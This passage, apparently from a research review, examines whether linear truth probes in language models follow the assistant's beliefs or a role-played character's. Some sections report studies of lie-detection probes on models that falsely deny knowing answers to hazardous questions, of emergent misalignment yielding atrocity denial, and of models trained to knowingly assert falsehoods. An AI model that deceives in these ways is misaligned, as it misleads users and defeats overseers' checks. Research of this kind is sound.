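The plain-statement probe is closest to the truth direction of Marks and Tegmark. The character's prompt made almost no difference to its score, which was low largely because the probe read activations at the last token of the statement. When the researchers trained and tested it on the token that ends the assistant's turn instead, its scores rose to 0.900 and 0.898. On Llama, a direction fitted on ordinary statements therefore mostly placed the characters' false claims on the false side.

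The result was different on Gemma 4. The chat-statement probe scored 0.672 when each answer had its own prompt and 0.215 when both followed the character's prompt, which is fairly close to the pattern for the speaker's belief. On Gemma 3, the same probe scored 0.735 and 0.668 in the same two conditions.

### Belief, likelihood or obedience

A low score under the character's prompt could have several causes, because the false answer is the one the character believes, the one the model is more likely to write and the one that complies with the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built three more tests, each of which sets truth against one of these explanations.

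- In the *likelihood* test, the model plays a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. After many rounds, in most of which it has answered wrongly, the next wrong answer is always more likely than the correct one.
- In the *persona belief* test, the model plays someone with a private false belief. For example, Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt says that her reply may agree or disagree with this view. The probe compares the answers 42 and 13.
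- In the *compliance* test, the prompt asks for an answer in a certain format. If it asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the correct answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer is "[11]", which follows it.

The table shows the AUROC of each probe on Llama.

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
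| Chat statements | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Apollo | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honesty PCA | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Motives | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Helpful AI | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Self-description | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. Only the Apollo probe did worse than guessing on the likelihood test, though several others were weak. On the compliance test, every probe except the self-description probe ranked the wrong answer higher most of the time. The self-description probe scored 0.956, but it ranked Nora's wrong answer above the correct one every time, so its success on compliance is not evidence that it detects truth.

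The results for Nora suggest that the speaker's belief doesn't explain the worst failures on Llama. The Did-You-Lie and helpful-AI probes had the lowest scores under the characters' prompts, yet they almost always ranked 42 above 13. But Nora is a simple character with one odd belief, which the prompt states outright. The model learned the astronomer's whole worldview from its training text, and might represent those beliefs differently.

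Compliance also explains only part of the results. The DolusChat probe had the lowest compliance score, 0.032, but the highest score of any earlier probe under the characters' prompts, 0.901. Obeying a rule about brackets may have little in common with staying in character. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the characters' prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounders they have not identified.

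The same probe could also give opposite results on different models. On the questions about characters like Nora, the plain-statement probe scored 0.621 on Llama, 0.906 on Gemma 3 and 0.001 on Gemma 4. The chat-statement probe scored 0.791, 0.000 and 1.000 on the same three models. On Gemma 4, the plain-statement direction almost always ranked the character's error above the truth. That result by itself would strongly support the speaker-belief reading, but changing the format of the training statements and the token that the probe reads reversed it. We therefore can't say in general whether a direction fitted on true and false statements follows a character's belief.

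### A probe trained on disobedient answers

The new probe uses logistic regression on the activations at the token that ends the assistant's turn. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, split equally among three formats. Two are the affirmative and negated statements used for the chat-statement probe. The third is a question with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labeled as correct.

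In this third format, the wrong answer follows the instruction and has more than 99% of the probability the model gives to the two answers. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would get these examples wrong, so training pushes it to use something else. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day questions to their training data for the same reason.

| Model | Own prompt | Character's prompt | Lowest score on the three extra tests |
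|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.964 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

The researchers expected the high scores on the extra tests because they had designed the training data to remove those confounders. The results on the characters are more informative, because the training data contained no characters. The disobedient answers seem to have caused the improvement. On Llama, a version trained without the chemical symbols did just as well, which rules out the extra topic as the cause. The gain was largest on Gemma 4, where the chat-statement probe had scored only 0.215 under the characters' prompts. But on Gemma 3, the DolusChat probe did slightly better than the new one (0.934 against 0.900).

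The new probe scored lowest on some of the fictional characters. For a wizard from the world of Harry Potter, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 under the character's prompt. One question for this character was "Is a winged horse a living animal?" Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training texts describe these characters' worlds so fully that models mix facts about them with facts about the real world. But the probe scored 0.997 on Llama for another fictional character, a Nazi governor of New York in a world where the Axis won the war.

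These results show that the model carries a signal independent of the character it is playing, at least for simple facts and one-line role-play prompts. A linear probe can recover what the default assistant would say about the Sun from the astronomer's reply. This contradicts a strong version of the speaker-belief reading, on which a model in character represents only what that character believes. But the activations could also represent the character's belief along another direction, which the probe would have learned to ignore.

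The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses this signal when it speaks in character. In Jayabahu's game, the probe trained on both allies and rivals detected the secret bit perfectly, but steering the reward-trained Gemma model along the probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000 at the layers and strengths tested. Von Klinski and colleagues measured only how well probes could recover the assistant's belief.

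### When honest and dishonest characters use the same words

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built another kind of lie detector from role-play. They averaged a model's activations while it played deceptive characters and subtracted the average for honest ones. They then tested whether these directions could detect when a model falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama 3.3 70B, 78 lies and 112 honest replies were exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

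When the words were identical, the three main role-play directions did no better than random directions could on Llama and Qwen, and at most marginally better on Gemma. On Mistral, one of them did better than that. These directions therefore seem to respond mainly to how a reply is worded, and a character who pretends not to know something can use exactly the same words as one who really doesn't know.

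Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction based on whether the model could answer a question. They used 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same denials after both kinds. They subtracted the average activations for one set from those for the other, so the direction didn't depend on the wording of the reply or on any character. On two models, this direction separated lies from honest denials with the same wording. It barely separated them on a third model and failed to on the fourth. The two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

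### Why one direction reversed and another held

Both main studies included Gemma 3 27B and trained a direction on correct answers that went against an instruction. The direction from Lampinen and colleagues reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, but the one from von Klinski and colleagues mostly did not, even on questions chosen because the character would get them wrong.

One possible reason is the length of the role-play. The characters' prompts are about a line long and the model answers a single question, whereas in the chakras conversation the model appears to have argued for its claims over many turns. Such shifts can also happen without a role-play prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues cite *The Assistant Axis* (2026) for evidence that models can drift into harmful personas while talking with emotionally vulnerable users. They say their study leaves open what happens in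 long conversations.

The models' initial knowledge may also matter, since a role might more easily change a weakly held view. Gemma answered only 77.8% of the questions about chakras correctly before the conversation, whereas von Klinski and colleagues kept only facts that the assistant stated consistently. One study also applied its probes to the word "Yes" or "No", and the other to the end of the assistant's turn. This difference could be important, since moving the plain-statement probe to the end of the turn raised its score on Llama from 0.607 to 0.898.

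In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, short prompts to play historical figures also barely moved a truth probe. An experiment could compare short prompts with long role-play directly by applying the new probe after every turn of the chakras conversation, and again when the model answers the same questions after a one-line prompt to play a believer in chakras. If the probe reversed during the conversation but not after the prompt, the length of the role-play would be the likely cause. If it did not reverse in either case, the earlier reversal would more likely have come from how Lampinen and colleagues fitted their direction.

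## How deeply does taking on a character change what the model represents as true?

Training a model to be a character might change what it represents as true more deeply than a prompt or a conversation does, because training alters the model's weights. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares the results of light and heavy ways of giving a model a character with each other and with those of a kind of training that makes models broadly harmful.

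### Darwin and the ether

To test whether a truth direction follows a character, researchers need to know what the character believes. This is hard to determine for invented characters, so Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used historical figures. Charles Darwin, for example, would probably have accepted the 19th-century theory, since abandoned by physicists, that light travels through an invisible medium called the luminiferous ether. He would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

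| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The ether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two false claims, one about the ether and one about the Sun. If the truth direction follows the facts or the assistant's usual beliefs, playing Darwin should affect both claims equally. If it follows Darwin's beliefs, only the claim about the ether should move to the true side.

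Sturgeon and colleagues had another model write 120 statements of each kind for each character, and they matched the two kinds of false statement by topic. The 15 characters were ten real people, including Thucydides, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five typical figures, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The researchers ran the main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated them on Qwen 3 8B.

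### Four ways to give a model a character

The lightest method is a system prompt that tells the model who it is. The second gives the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's birthplace, education and habits, without naming the character. The third is fine-tuning (further training) on 300 answers in the character's voice to questions such as whether people can truly change.

The heaviest method is Open Character Training, which Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed as a public version of the methods that AI companies use to shape their assistants' personalities. It has three stages:

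1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements that describe the character.
2. A teacher model answers many prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers them without it. Training then teaches the second model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
3. The model writes 10,000 reflections on its new character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and then trains on these texts.

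Maiya and colleagues used it to give assistants particular dispositions, such as sarcasm or malevolence. Prompts designed to break superficial role-play were less effective on these characters than on characters created by a prompt or by steering. This result is about behavior and doesn't show whether the training changes what a model represents as true.

The lighter methods also worked well, judged by behavior. Llama identified itself as the character in 100% of its answers with the prompt and 98% after fine-tuning, but only 50% with 32 biographical examples, because it often failed to recognize the more obscure figures. So if a truth probe's output barely changes with the prompt or fine-tuning, it can't be because the model failed to take on the role.

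### What the protection gap measures

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements and measured how each character changed its scores. Their main measure is the *protection gap*:

protection gap = (change for falsehoods the character would believe) − (change for matched falsehoods the character would reject).

The table shows the average changes at layer 30 of Llama, in the probe's raw scores.

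| Statements | Prompt | 32 examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, character would believe them | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| False, character would reject them | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| True, character would believe them | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |
| Protection gap | +0.97 | +0.88 | +1.60 |

Every kind of statement scored lower when the model was in character, including true ones, and the character's false beliefs fell least. The resulting gap was positive for all 15 characters with each method, so the character does affect the direction. But the false beliefs stayed on the false side, so a positive gap doesn't mean that the model came to represent the ether as real.

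On Llama, some of the effect has little to do with the particular character. When the researchers replaced a character's 32 biographical answers with answers from the other characters' lives, the gap was still +0.67, about three-quarters of the original. With neutral encyclopedia facts, it was about +0.35. Biographical answers from several historical people seem to be enough to make Llama favor old theories somewhat. On Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

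The choice of layer also matters. The researchers trained the probe on bare statements but applied it to text in a chat format. On ordinary true and false statements in that format, it did no better than guessing at layers 24 to 30 of Llama and worked only in deeper layers. The figures from layer 30 are therefore doubtful. At layer 56, the gap was +0.86 with the prompt, +0.46 with the examples, +0.93 with fine-tuning and +0.56 with Open Character Training. The fine-tuned models also had the character's prompt, so fine-tuning added very little to the gap that the prompt produced alone.

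### A scale from false to true

The protection gap can't show how close a statement is to the true side. For that, Sturgeon and colleagues use another scale, on which 0 is the average score of ordinary false statements and 1 is the average score of ordinary true ones:

position = (score − false average) / (true average − false average).

If the false statements average −3 and the true ones +2, a statement with a score of −1 is at 0.4 on the scale. The researchers recalculate both averages for each model, so a statement can move up the scale even if its raw score falls, as long as the scores of the ordinary statements fall further.

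After fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on Llama, only 0.05 higher than before, while true statements that the characters would also have believed scored 0.86. On Qwen, the false beliefs rose by 0.04 to 0.36. By this measure, fine-tuning a model to be Darwin makes it output the claim that the ether exists but hardly changes how it represents that claim.

### Emergent misalignment as a comparison

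To see what a larger change would look like, Sturgeon and colleagues used *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. After they trained Llama on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time, up from 0%. They also studied two Qwen models, which did so 10% and 12.6% of the time.

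They tested these models on 13 categories of statement, most of which had nothing to do with medicine. In Llama, statements that denied historical atrocities, including the Holocaust, moved 0.29 towards the true side, and praise for figures such as Hitler and Stalin moved 0.27. Conspiracy theories moved 0.16, and false statements about ordinary facts moved only 0.01. The first two categories also moved most in both Qwen models. None of these movements put the harmful claims on the true side.

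Many of the statements are partly value judgments, for example that Stalin was a great leader. A probe trained on city locations and Spanish vocabulary may measure something other than factual belief when applied to them. The denials are a better test because they make factual claims, and the probe's scores for them shifted just as much.

### Do the models stand by their claims?

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested belief through behavior, using methods adapted from Slocum and colleagues' work on implanted facts. They wrote a false claim as if the model had just made it, then had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The table compares the probe results with how often Llama defended the claim.

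| Training | Probe result | What the probe result measures | Layer | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +0.05 | Rise in the character's false beliefs | 30 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | Rise in the character's false beliefs, minus the rise in matched falsehoods the character would reject | 30 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Average rise in claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible | 56 | 56% |

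The probe results in this table use the same scale but measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the three kinds of training. For a fairer comparison, the researchers ran a control experiment in which they trained Llama to be the mathematician Ada Lovelace with as many examples as they used for a misaligned model. With 7,049 examples, the probe score at layer 56 rose by 0.17 for Lovelace's false beliefs and by 0.44 for the misaligned model's harmful claims. The Lovelace model defended 3% of its claims, and the misaligned model defended 46%. With 4,000 examples, the changes in probe score were −0.03 for Lovelace and +0.18 for the misaligned model. Emergent misalignment therefore had a larger effect on Llama than the Lovelace training did, even with equal amounts of training, though the amount of training also made a large difference.

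The fine-tuned Darwin usually backed down without leaving the role. Challenged about the ether, he replied that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This could be good acting, because the prompt describes Darwin as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty. But the fine-tuned characters defended true claims 65% of the time, so modesty alone doesn't explain why they gave up the false ones so easily. They were also more likely to defend a false claim if the probe had scored it higher. The rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one standard deviation above.

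Open Character Training made the models defend their characters' false beliefs much more often, at a rate of 62%. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the researchers' summary on LessWrong, reports that models rarely defended matched falsehoods that their characters would have rejected, whichever method had created the character. The higher rate is therefore specific to the character's beliefs. On Llama, Open Character Training also lowered the scores of true claims that the character would have denied, such as continental drift for Darwin, while the lighter methods didn't.

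### What a character would say and what is true

A model could represent a character's opinions without changing what it represents as true. To look for a separate representation of those opinions, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods a character would believe from falsehoods the character would reject. The probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means identical directions. The truth direction therefore doesn't simply represent what the character would say.

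It is less certain what the new direction represents. Abandoned theories such as the ether may sound different from claims that nobody believed, or books may mention them more or less often, so a probe could tell the two apart without detecting any particular person's opinion. An experimenter could check this with a claim that one character believes and another rejects. If the direction represents the character's belief, the claim's position along it should depend on which character the model is playing.

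Training can also rotate the truth direction itself. The researchers measure this by fitting a new probe to the trained model and comparing it with the original. For the fine-tuned characters, the paper reports a cosine of 0.97 at layer 30 and 0.82 at layer 56. The comparable figures for the other methods are also from layer 56.

| Training of Llama | Cosine at layer 56 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.82 | 35° |
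| Emergent misalignment | 0.58 | 55° |
| Open Character Training | 0.40 | 66° |

The LessWrong summary contrasts the rotation under emergent misalignment with the "near-perfect stability" of the fine-tuned characters' probes. This fits the layer 30 figure. At layer 56, fine-tuning the characters also causes a noticeable rotation, though a smaller one than under emergent misalignment. The largest rotation among the fine-tuned characters comes from a method designed to instill a character.

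When training rotates the truth direction, the results depend on whether statements are measured along the old direction or the new one. For emergent misalignment, the shift on atrocity denial is 0.48 along the old direction and 0.29 along the new one. For Open Character Training, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood at layer 56 is 0.04 along the old direction and 0.20 along the new one. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute most of this reduction to the scale, because the gap grows to 0.39 if they keep the old direction but recalculate the averages for true and false statements in the trained model. When they removed the direction for what the character would say from the activations, 61% of the original gap remained. The effect of Open Character Training on Llama therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

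On Qwen, the choice of probe even changes which method has the larger gap. With probes retrained on each model, the gap was 0.089 for Open Character Training and 0.047 for fine-tuning. With the original probe, it was 0.050 for Open Character Training and 0.089 for fine-tuning.

### A different character or a different worldview?

Sturgeon and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum by how much they change what the model represents as true. Ordinary role-play changes what the model says but hardly changes this representation, while emergent misalignment changes both. Their summary suggests that this is because fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, and emergent misalignment gives it a different worldview.

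The first half of this explanation has good support. Fine-tuned models sounded like their characters, but they gave up the characters' false beliefs under mild pressure and reasoned from them only 36% of the time, compared with 82% for the misaligned Llama. The second half has weaker support, because the misaligned models defended and reasoned from false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts, where the probe's readings had barely changed. A category's defense rate wasn't reliably related to how far the readings for its claims had shifted. A model that defends a false claim about geography while still representing it as false may have learned to defend whatever it has just said.

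That can't be the full explanation, because the misaligned Llama defended its harmful falsehoods 55% of the time and ordinary truths only 35% of the time. It may have learned to act as someone who knowingly says false things and sticks to them. This would explain its behavior without a change of worldview, but not why atrocity denial moved towards the true side.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, give another reason to doubt that misalignment comes from adopting false beliefs. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on false outcomes of 12 recent events, one at a time. For one set of training answers, they prompted the model that wrote them to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other set, the prompt described a world where the outcome had happened. They removed the prompts before training.

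The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Within that version, the most misaligned models asserted the false outcome but still represented it as false, judging by a truth probe that scored the real outcome well above it. The models that had fully accepted the false outcome were the least misaligned. Across the events, the correlation between misalignment and the gap in probe scores was 0.96.

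The two studies don't contradict each other, because they probed different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the falsehood the model had learned to assert. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly tested harmful claims that weren't in the training data. A model might still represent bad medical advice as false while changing how it represents claims about the Holocaust. Neither study reports both measurements on the same model.

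A misaligned model may also be playing a character. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained other models on wrong answers about subjects such as arithmetic and cooking, and found that the models' activations moved along directions associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and ruthless scheming. They also cite earlier work that found an internal feature for a toxic persona, which researchers could use to predict and control emergent misalignment. If harmful training selects a malicious character, the truth direction might move because that character would deny atrocities. The difference between Darwin and the misaligned model would then be how firmly training had established the character.

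The results from Open Character Training fit a spectrum between selecting a character and changing a worldview better than a sharp division between the two. The training is meant to create a character, yet its models defended their characters' false beliefs about as often as the misaligned models defended theirs.

Emergent misalignment is also an unstable standard of comparison. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that it depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that internal changes during training didn't reliably coincide with changes in behavior. Sturgeon and colleagues saw the same two categories move most in three different models, so the pattern is unlikely to be purely an accident of the data, but their evidence for the exact size of the shift is weaker.

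### Why the role-play studies disagree

The shifts for Darwin and the other characters were small, whereas Lampinen and colleagues saw reversals during conversations, and von Klinski and colleagues saw them in some earlier probes. The three studies differ in several ways.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues | von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama, Qwen | Mainly Gemma | Llama, Gemma |
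| Turn that contains the tested claim | The user's | The model's | The model's |
| Source of the claim | Another model | "Yes" and "No" supplied by the researchers | The model's own answers |
| Token read | End of the statement | "Yes" or "No" | Depends on the probe |
| Topic | The character's field and period | The conversation's topic, or general facts | Facts the character denies |
| Probe's training data | Plain statements outside a chat | Questions with both answers, including opposite day | Eight earlier methods and a new set with disobedient answers |

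The most important difference may be which turn contains the statement. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that Sturgeon and colleagues put the false statements in the user's message, which leaves unclear whether the model would make them itself. If a user tells a model playing Darwin that the ether transmits light, the speaker is the user, and the model has no particular reason to think that the user shares Darwin's views. A direction that represented the speaker's belief might therefore show little shift. This makes the small shifts weaker evidence against the speaker-belief reading than against the claim that a model in character judges everything it reads by the character's beliefs. None of the three studies applied a truth probe to the same statement in both turns.

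The use of supplied text is a less likely explanation. Lampinen and colleagues saw reversals in both scripted and live conversations. In von Klinski and colleagues' experiments on Llama, the ten probes' average AUROC was 0.778 when each answer followed its own prompt, 0.798 when both followed the assistant's prompt and 0.676 when both followed the character's. Moving the false answers to the assistant's prompt, which had not produced them, therefore did not lower the average AUROC.

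The choice of token affects the results, but not in a consistent direction. Reading the end of the assistant's turn improved the performance of von Klinski and colleagues' plain-statement probe on the 15 characters, but it lowered the AUROC from 0.621 to 0.465 on the questions about characters like Nora, who privately believes a false sum. Nobody has repeated the experiments on Darwin with the token that Lampinen and colleagues used, or repeated Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with the token used for Darwin.

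The probes' training data can't explain the conflict by itself. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probes on opposite-day answers and still saw reversals, while Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs only on plain statements and saw none.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the models, since some of von Klinski and colleagues' probes gave opposite results on Llama and Gemma. The two studies broadly agree on Llama, where von Klinski and colleagues' plain-statement probe, the one most like Sturgeon and colleagues' probe, weakly favored the truth and did not reverse. The result may be weak partly because the probe read layer 18, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on bare text transfers poorly to chats in Llama's shallower layers.

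The remaining difference between the two studies is topic. The reversals in Lampinen and colleagues' long conversations mainly affected claims about the subject under discussion. Sturgeon and colleagues used biographical examples about matters such as Darwin's education and habits, and deliberately included little about his theories. The model could therefore read 32 exchanges about Darwin's life without arguing for the ether. This suggests that a long context isn't enough to reverse the direction, and that the model may also need to have defended the claim, or a closely related one, in one of its own turns.

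## Which of the voices in a model counts as the model's own?

According to the model-belief reading, a truth direction carries the model's own credence. When a model plays Darwin or a Ptolemaic astronomer, researchers usually compare the character's claims with what the default assistant would say. But the assistant is also a character, one that developers trained the model to play. A defender of the model-belief reading therefore has to say who the believer is. There are three main candidates:

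- *The default assistant.* The model's beliefs are those of the character it plays when no prompt asks for another.
- *The underlying network.* The network that produces every character has a view of its own, as a novelist does.
- *No single subject.* Characters or conversations may have beliefs, but no one set of beliefs belongs to the model as a whole.

### An actor with nobody behind the role

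Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a language model can infer what a text's likely author believes and wants, and use this to continue the text. The model then represents the author's beliefs, which it need not share.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues extend this way of thinking to chatbots. They apply words such as "knows" and "thinks" to the character the network plays, to avoid ascribing to the network human characteristics it lacks. In *Mask or Mind?* (2026), Berger and Dung compare this to how we talk about theater. We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without thinking that the actor made this mistake.

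A human actor has beliefs apart from those of his role, but Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot's behavior as "role play all the way down". They imagine a chatbot told to sell cars for more than they are worth, while the network's weights encode the true values. Berger and Dung read this as a case where the character believes the cars are worth less and intends to deceive the buyer, but the network has neither the belief nor the intention. A probe could recover the true values without finding anything that the network believes.

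Shanahan is more open to talk of chatbots' beliefs in the later *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). He is still wary of taking such talk literally for simple chatbots, but he expects it to become more legitimate as developers enhance them.

### The assistant and its author

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and that each post-training example then serves as evidence about which of them the assistant is. If a careful persona would be three times as likely as a sarcastic one to give the answer in an example, that example triples the odds of the careful persona relative to the sarcastic one.

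Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to discuss the assistant's beliefs, as we would those of a character in a novel, but riskier to attribute beliefs to the network. Yet to predict behavior with the persona selection model, we ask what the assistant would do "according to the beliefs of the post-trained LLM". The account therefore seems to involve both the assistant's beliefs about the world and the network's beliefs about the assistant.

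In one of their examples, a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know that this is wrong and want the character to make a mistake, or may believe it too. A truth direction that represents the author's belief should classify the statement as false in the first case and true in the second, while one that represents the character's belief should classify it as true in both. Marks and colleagues think that when an assistant miscounts the letter R in "strawberry", the network probably lacks the correct answer too.

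They leave open how far the network itself is an agent behind the characters it produces. At one extreme, it is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it is a neutral simulation engine, which they compare to the laws of physics, and only the characters have goals. If the engine has no beliefs either, the network can't be the voice that counts as the model's own.

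### Playing a character or being one

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sets aside whether models have real beliefs. In his terms, a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behavior as if it had the belief. This is a low standard, and Chalmers accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of an apartment.

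Chalmers then asks what has a chatbot's quasi-beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarizes his reasoning. The weights are just numbers that compute nothing by themselves. A particular computer is also a poor candidate because it serves many users at once and a company can move a conversation between machines. The company can switch models partway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner. Chalmers concludes that the partner is a *thread*, a series of computing steps that each receive the conversation so far. On this view, one network supports as many believers as it has conversations, and a probe on its activations reads only the part of a thread that runs on that network.

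Chalmers also distinguishes playing a character from *realizing* it, which means having the character's mental states. According to Berger and Dung, Chalmers thinks the difference depends on how persistent the behavior is. A system realizes a character if it always behaves as the character would. This favors the default assistant as the model's own voice, because the model returns to it whenever no prompt asks for someone else.

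Jack Lindsey, who co-proposed the persona selection model, doubts that the assistant is special in this way. The forum post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes Chalmers as saying that Claude "realizes the assistant".

Lindsey replied with the example of a transcript in which the model writes John F. Kennedy's lines, such as "I was born in 1917." It would be odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, and Lindsey sees little evidence that networks represent the assistant differently from other characters.

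According to the post, the two roles differ in how well they fit what the model encounters. A model that took itself to be Kennedy could not sign a check or phone his wife, and it would notice that it knows every common programming language. But if it takes itself to be an AI assistant, it finds the users, files and code interpreters it expects. This explains why training might favor the assistant as the model's picture of itself, but it is less clear that the same applies to beliefs about astronomy.

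Congdon objects that a single prompt can turn the assistant into a villain and reverse its quasi-beliefs at once, so the concept of quasi-belief may explain little. Requiring a role to persist partly answers this objection, since a role that one message can reverse is a poor candidate for realization. Gemma's readings on consciousness fit this description because they swung with each turn of a scripted debate. But Berger and Dung point out that nobody has settled how persistent a role must be, so a character that lasts through a long conversation is harder to judge.

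A probe alone can't settle whether a model has beliefs of its own or only plays characters that have them, because people on both sides could have predicted the same result. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that works like a belief. Someone who thinks the model has beliefs will call it one of the model's beliefs, and someone who thinks the model only plays roles will say it represents a character's belief.

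### An argument for one underlying estimate

A defender of the network as the believer could argue that all its characters draw on a single estimate of the facts:

1. Well-informed writers mostly write what is true, so a model needs the facts to predict their text.
2. It is more economical to store each fact once and adjust it for each speaker than to store every speaker's beliefs separately.
3. Training favors economical solutions, so it should produce an estimate of each fact that doesn't depend on the speaker.
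4. This estimate is the model's own credence.

A model could save a lot of space by storing the facts once, along with each speaker's errors. Suppose it has to represent what 1,000 speakers think about 10,000 claims. Storing every opinion separately takes 10 million entries. If each speaker is wrong about only 100 claims, storing the 10,000 facts and 100,000 exceptions takes 110,000 entries. Marks and colleagues likewise expect deep learning to reuse mechanisms that a network already has, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes.

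**Does prediction require the facts?** Strictly, to predict text, a model only needs to represent what each speaker believes, not who is right. This is less plausible for text that depends on something other than opinion, such as a temperature log or a program's output. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can't continue reliably unless it can multiply. The first step of the argument is therefore more convincing for arithmetic than for subjects a model learns about mainly from what people say.

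**The most economical estimate need not be the true one.** Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 speakers share a misconception. A model that stores the fact needs 600 exceptions for that claim, but one that stores the misconception needs only 400. Minimizing exceptions therefore favors the most common opinion. The facts have an advantage because they fit together, so a model might work out many of them from a few principles. But a false doctrine can be systematic too, and in Krestnikov's small models the preference for correct solutions disappeared when the errors followed one consistent rule.

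The most compact arrangement might also have several baselines. Ptolemaic astronomers agree about much, so a model could store their shared doctrine once and adjust it for each author. This is one reason to expect many belief-like features, though researchers dispute how many there are. Steele and colleagues found a shared value slot, which shows that models can reuse one format for belief and reality. But the slot held whichever color was needed to answer the question, so it was not a fixed record of the facts.

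**Would a shared estimate be the model's own belief?** For each token, pretraining minimizes

−log p(next token | preceding text).

The next-token prediction loss penalizes the model for giving the actual next token a low probability. It doesn't distinguish the model's opinion from its representation of someone else's.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use this to argue, in *Are Language Models Rational?*, that pretrained models have no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a head chef when you aren't. A pretrained model's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly. Any accurate model of the world they contain is there to help with prediction, so a simpler, false one that predicted text equally well would be just as good. On this account, a pretrained model would not believe the facts it stores,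 even if it stored each one only once.

Hofweber and colleagues think that post-training can change this, because rewarding a model for truthful answers makes its internal states serve truth as well as prediction, and some of them can then become beliefs. But developers reward the assistant's answers, so the argument supports the claim that the assistant has beliefs more directly than the claim that the model has a speaker-independent estimate of what is true. Human raters can also only reward answers they think are true, which brings back the problem of the human simulator.

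The network and the assistant may still share an estimate. If developers reward the assistant for accuracy, training may most easily achieve this by connecting the assistant to the best information already in the network. There is also some evidence that post-training affects more than the assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide whether the assistant's next task was a probability problem (heads) or helping to poison a city's water supply (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained network typically gave each outcome about half the probability. The assistant's preferences therefore influenced text in the user's voice, although the experiment didn't test whether its factual beliefs do the same.

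The argument makes a shared estimate plausible, particularly where text depends on the facts rather than on what people think. It doesn't show that there is only one such estimate, that it is correct where most people are wrong, or that it belongs to the model. An estimate would still have to meet standards such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria to count as the model's own, and more than one might meet them.

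### Default belief as a working standard

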